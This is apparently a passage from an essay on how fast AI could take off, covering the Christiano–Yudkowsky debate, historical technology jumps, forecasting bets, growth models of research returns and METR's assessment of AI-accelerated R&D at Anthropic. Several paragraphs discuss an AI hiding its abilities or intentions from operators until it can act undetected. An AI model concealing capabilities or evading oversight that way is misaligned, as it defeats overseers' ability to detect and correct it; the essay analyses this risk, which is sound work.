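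Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, a little over 1% of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. The post calls this comparison very forced, but it shows that a continuous process can still be over quickly.

### How often does technology jump?

Christiano said that his argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The most thorough check on this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record of 600 units has been rising by 2 units a year and somebody reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at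 least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

They examined 38 trends and found 63 events that put at least one trend ten years or more ahead of schedule. Only ten of those events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
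- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a single span
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in altitude
- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

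About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The share among all trends is probably lower, because the researchers had picked ones that seemed likely to jump. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

Many of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Product features, such as a ship's size, jumped far more often than other measures. This fits Christiano's view that most inventions start out crude and become important only after years of improvement. Computer chess, one of only two AI trends in the study, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

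The Atlantic flight is better evidence for Yudkowsky. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean because none of them could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI could make a similar jump if it steadily got better at most of a job but was worth little until it could do all of it. Still, anyone following aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.

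### Nuclear weapons or ordinary inventions?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in an online chat in September 2021. Christiano said AI would be like early computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to think it would be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said he could just as well point to the Wright brothers, who did not build on an earlier aeroplane that flew slightly less well.

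Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' plane needed a lot of improvement before it mattered, and that by then aviation had become an industry. He thought even the atomic bomb was less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected of AI, because it took years, tens of billions of dollars and a country outspending everyone else on weapons. Grace added that by the time physicists understood a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. The bomb is therefore a poor comparison for AI, which companies had been developing in the open for years.

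Go was a harder case for Christiano. He first estimated that DeepMind's programs had put computer Go about five years ahead of its earlier trend, then raised this to about ten after going through the figures. AI Impacts would have counted a jump of that size. His explanation was that few people had worked on Go before, which left easy gains for DeepMind. If so, such jumps should become rarer as more money goes into AI.

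They also disagreed about whether AI progress would show up in world output. Yudkowsky thought a self-driving car that could handle 99 per cent of situations was almost worthless economically, and that regulators would be slow to approve even a perfect one. AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, he thought, because design was no longer what delayed vaccines. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In all these cases, he expected the economy to grow normally until AI could get around the obstacles, after which everyone would die.

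The writer Gwern raised a similar problem with a common measure of AI itself, how well a language model predicts the next word. OpenAI's GPT models had improved on this measure fairly smoothly, but Gwern pointed out that no one had been able to tell from the curve when a model would become useful. Christiano answered that he would happily predict more practical things, such as how much people would pay for AI or how many jobs it would do. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures too, Christiano wanted him to suggest another. That was a fair demand, since a theory is very hard to test if it allows any curve to be smooth until the last moment.

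The published conversations seem to have shifted opinion slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Christiano's description of takeoff would prove correct fell by about 4 points, to 69 per cent. In a small survey that used a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

### The Olympiad bet

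Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet. Christiano expected steady progress, and Yudkowsky expected steady progress until a sudden end, so for most purposes they predicted the same next few years. They disagreed about the end, but nobody could collect on a bet about that.

They eventually found one question to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano recorded the bet in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. According to a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the question was whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold under the time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano's first estimate was about 4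 per cent, which he doubled after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42 (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language (statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). The company also said it had not built the model specially for the Olympiad (*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*).

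Yudkowsky had given this outcome a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano 8 per cent, but it is weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which means doubling the odds that Yudkowsky had the better view. Someone who had put the chance of that at one in five would move to one in three. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about a tenth.

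Even a doubling overstates what the result implies about how abrupt takeoff will be. Neither man had derived his figure precisely from his theory of takeoff, and a steady trend steeper than Christiano expected would have produced the same result. Christiano wrote in his 2022 post that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, but that estimate concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how suddenly. Two companies also reached the same score within days of each other, which would be surprising if a single project were leaping ahead.

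### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, who had tested Christiano's definition against history, did not expect a slow takeoff and had put the chance of a hard one at 70 per cent. He also argued that world output was the wrong measure, because people might lose control of AI well before the economy sped up. In April 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how this could happen. One co-author was Scott Alexander, who had written *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

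In the scenario, a leading American company automates programming in early 2027, then automates AI research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. The authors estimated the speed by guessing how long human researchers would need for each step without AI and dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need ten years for a step and AI makes research 25 times as fast, the step takes about five months.

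This takeoff is gradual in the sense that AI passes through every stage Christiano's argument requires. But it does so mostly inside one company, and too quickly for the rest of the economy to make much use of the intermediate systems. World output would not have four years to double first, so the takeoff is fast by his definition. Someone can therefore accept that weaker AI comes first and still expect superintelligence within a year of automated research.

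In early 2026 the group behind the scenario graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of the predicted pace. If everything kept to that pace, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become 48, moving the date from the end of 2027 to spring 2029. The final stretch, from automated programming to superintelligence, would take a little over a year instead of about nine months, which would still be a fast takeoff. But people did most of the research during the period graded, so the results can't confirm or refute the claim about what happens once AI does it.

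El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) object in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that such projections use vague definitions and ignore how laws and politics shape technical progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published the same month as the scenario. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations are slow to adopt new methods and people are careful where mistakes have serious consequences.

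Their point is a strong objection to a forecast of rapid growth in the whole economy, but a weaker one to "AI 2027", in which only the AI companies have to adopt AI quickly. Those companies have the skills and the motive to do so. The disagreement is then about how much automated research can achieve without waiting for experiments, chips or information from the outside world.

### Does the danger still depend on speed?

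In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely, because they train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece. They then repeat Yudkowsky's older argument that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would take the resources people need to live. Neither argument depends on the speed of takeoff. But they also claim that people will get only one chance to get this right, and Yudkowsky had earlier based that claim mainly on a fast takeoff.

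Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that it left out most of the case for a fast takeoff even though its conclusion still depended on one. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the conclusion did not depend on a fast takeoff. On this view, developers can learn only from AI that can't kill everyone, and what they learn has to work the first time on AI that can, however slowly AI reaches that point.

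Harms is right that a slow takeoff doesn't remove the boundary, but it changes how much people know when they reach it. In a fast takeoff, the last harmless system might be far less capable than the first dangerous one, while in a slow takeoff the two could be nearly identical, and developers might have studied the harmless one for months.

Yudkowsky had given an answer to this in 2021. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have a good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it misbehaved. That reason would disappear once the AI was certain it could hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large change in behaviour, and months of good conduct would be weak evidence of how the AI would behave later.

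The argument doesn't strictly need a fast takeoff, but without one it depends heavily on AI systems hiding their intentions well. In a slow takeoff, some systems would presumably try this before they were good at it, and people could catch them and stop development. People might instead ignore the warning or fail to fix the cause, and Yudkowsky expected they would. His fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about companies and governments, and relying on it makes the certainty in the book's title harder to defend.

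El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object instead that nobody has observed an AI architecture that can improve itself autonomously. That is an objection to the intelligence explosion, which the book's main argument doesn't depend on. They also say that people's failure to understand how models work doesn't prove that the models have strategies of their own. This is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only say that developers can't rule such strategies out.

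A slow takeoff may be more dangerous in some ways. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, pointed out that nobody could count on the world staying the same long enough to carry out a careful plan. Fairly stupid AI systems might also do fatal damage before any system learned to improve itself. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that his worry about AI had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, because it is easy to change the future by creating new competitors with different goals.

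## Is AI research now speeding itself up?

AI is now speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, but nobody has shown that the feedback can sustain itself. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI. A doubling is far from a runaway takeoff, and whether it becomes one depends largely on how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

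### When does the loop speed up?

Researchers usually express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much AI work a developer gets from a given stock of chips. If r is 2, doubling the total research done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

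1. Doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much AI work, so research goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings come faster and faster. In the simplest growth equation, dI/dt = I^k, with I standing for software efficiency, it amounts to k = 2 − 1/r. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go as follows:

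| r | k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.83 | about 17,900 years | about 11,600 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1,023 years | 512 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 16 days |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 | 2.5 years | 4 days |

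Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

This leaves out crowding. Ord sets out a version economists use, which has two separate obstacles. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work, so progress grows only as their number raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. Later ideas are also harder to find, and β measures how much harder. The loop accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1. But the exponent k is 1 + λ − β, so for a given r above 1, crowding makes the acceleration gentler. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25 and k is 1.1, whereas without crowding the same r would give a k of 1.2. Crowding could be severe among thousands of copies of one AI model, since they may all have the same ideas.

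Ord also points out that this kind of growth is an explosion of labour. The same chips run more and more AI researchers, none of which needs to be cleverer than the first. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

With r above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, after which the equation gives infinite efficiency. At r = 2 that happens after about 3.4 years. Ord shows that efficiency can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. In one of his examples, successive doublings take roughly one unit of time, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the doubling times add up without limit, so efficiency stays finite. The first few doublings would look much the same on either path.

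### How large is r?

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI first takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They based this on how much less computing power newer models need to match older ones, compared with the growth in research effort. They expected r to fall as software approached its limits, but still thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

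Their central estimate is only just above the threshold, and the range covers almost every possible outcome. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes two and a half years at the top of the range and about 18,000 years at the bottom. An estimate this uncertain is a good reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously, though it gives little reason to expect one.

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that nobody has given good support for the growth premises in the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom. The claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people is extraordinary, he says, so its supporters have to provide the evidence. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest step, hardware has physical limits, and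 performance tends to rise slowly even when resources grow exponentially.

Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Economists estimate that keeping chip density doubling at its regular pace took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Hanson had asked for figures like these in 1998, and they confirm his suspicion that adding designers had not shortened the doubling time.

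However, the same figures imply an r well above 1. Over those four decades chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. So ideas can get much harder to find and a loop can still accelerate, provided that each advance adds more research ability than the next one needs. (Chip makers also spent vast sums on factories, so this figure probably overstates what research alone achieved.)

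Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. A thousandfold increase in efficiency would give a company a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they might be no better at hard problems than the original ones. So the labour explosion could happen without producing anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine. Thorstad is also right about the burden of proof, since a model that assumes a value of r isn't evidence for that value.

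### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Suppose that, with a fixed number of chips, twice as much thinking makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. With r = 1.2, each doubling then takes about 1.26 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Their first calculation suggested that more labour could make up for scarce computing power. In their second, they measured experiments against the size of the best models of the day, and the result suggested that both were needed together. Data on four companies over ten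 years are too limited to settle the matter, and people did the research throughout that period.

Which of the two calculations applies depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale. If small experiments are informative enough, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them, so the supply of chips limits research less as the software improves. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest models, a fixed stock of chips can run only a few at a time, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson has argued that better researchers would also design more informative experiments and stop the unpromising ones early.

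Some people inside the companies think computing power matters a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate from an interview with the researcher Noam Brown that a leading company would probably make less progress than it does today if it employed the most brilliant people in the world but had a hundredth of the computing power. This is an opinion about an extreme case, but it counts against the idea that enough intelligence can make up for anything.

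However well AI chooses what to test, the time each test takes also matters. In Luuk's simulations, slower tests hardly changed the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one, but they held both agents back. An AI could therefore be a much better researcher than any person and still spend most of a year waiting for training runs.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Pistillo and colleagues explain that "leads" means level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above level 3, the level at which AI does large parts of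 a task under close direction. Anthropic reported no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't check the ratings. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

Counts of AI activity have the same weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such figures risk measuring quantity instead of quality. To work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They produced text that would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read full-time, but that doesn't mean they did 4,000 years' worth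 of mathematics.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much research had sped up from the increase in code. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half on other work, and each project needs a fixed amount of both, then even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that people are using the extra code for something other than more of the same projects.

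Researchers may have learned to substitute coding for other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run. If coding and other work contribute equally, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times as much research. In every standard economic model Kwa tried, the gain per researcher was above a factor of two.

Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some commenters on his note doubted this. One wrote that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. AI may also write longer programs for the same job. Kwa gave the conclusion as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

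Some tests of AI as a researcher have had less impressive results. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was and pointed out that scores on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat.

Staff at the companies give much higher estimates of their own gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for an older model. The numbers came from informal polls, and METR gave them very little weight.

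METR had good reason for this, because in its 2025 experiment experienced programmers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed. They did some tasks with the tools and some without, and afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had actually been 19 per cent slower with them. AI tools have improved a lot since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions from a staff survey, objecting to the sample size, the framing and the wording of the questions.

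### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids some of these problems because METR measured the models instead of asking people how fast they were working. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

The main result is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From October 2025 the score for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

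METR then looked for the cause. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures had suggested that unusually heavy computing use might explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model. If so, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speedup, though METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

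The estimated speedup depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a sudden acceleration. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest for AI developers to train on.

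METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes understated how much models had improved at real work.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public had missed the acceleration because companies keep their best models to themselves. Someone who looked only at released models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and they also help explain why estimates of the speedup kept rising. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models.

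Anthropic had also concluded in the Opus 5.5 documentation that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace. This is compatible with METR's result, because if the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of about 1.8. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules depend on how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

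METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

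Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the removals mean nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the main argument. METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

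### Could the speedup sustain itself?

A doubling of pace doesn't show that r is above 1. If AI always helped by the same amount, progress would stay at twice its earlier pace. An explosion requires each new model to speed up research more than the last one did, by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. METR's later result doesn't refute them, because people and a growing supply of chips were still driving much of the progress, and even weak feedback can noticeably speed that up.

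METR looked for obstacles that might stop further acceleration and saw no significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data in the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. This assessment, which Whitfill worked on, is the most relevant evidence so far on the objections about chips. But METR said it was not confident in the conclusion, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind the conclusion.

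Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation could put full automation of AI research less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that AI would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index had only recently risen above 1 per cent, though, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's statement that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Even a correct forecast of full automation would show only when the condition on r begins to apply, not whether AI will meet it.

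METR's figures are evidence against the confident sceptics' view. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Thorstad can still argue that the growth premises are unproven, but Anthropic's progress sped up when he would have expected growing difficulty to slow it.

### What do researchers expect?

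*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Most of the interviewees described the same path, in which AI first helps programmers, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs whole research cycles. One academic expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to then try to remove them "by all means". The interviewees disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who know more about current progress but also have more incentive to believe in it.

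The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through a training programme for AI safety researchers. They told participants that an intelligence explosion meant "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needed no human help. Exponential growth is the borderline case, k = 1, so someone could accept that definition without expecting the growth rate to rise.

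In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a far larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question described a loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those asked thought the argument had at least roughly even odds of being correct, much as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. So belief in a rapid feedback loop is common well outside the rationalist community. But few of the respondents could have seen a company's internal records, and the survey came before most of the measurements described here.

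### How does this differ from a seed AI?

The seed AI imagined in 2001 was a single program that would learn to understand and rewrite its own code, perhaps in hours. Today, AI systems help build their successors inside large companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Under human direction, the agents improve the methods, data and code for the next model, which the company must then train on expensive chips made by other firms.

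A cycle in which one AI model helps build the next takes much longer than Yudkowsky imagined. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If each model helped build the next, one cycle took a month or more. Ord's work on generation times shows that delays like these limit how explosive growth can be.

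Several companies are running similar loops at once, as Hanson would have expected. But the secrecy is closer to what Shulman, in 2008, expected of a leader. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reason given for keeping it internal was that selling it would help competitors. Interviewees also pointed out that serving customers uses chips that could otherwise be used for research.

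By Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, no hard takeoff had begun by late 2026, because AI still needed significant human input to improve. But that input is shrinking. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. A cycle of improvement that takes weeks still gives people time to examine each model before it helps build the next, but only if they work quickly. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic seems to have finished training two new models before it ended.
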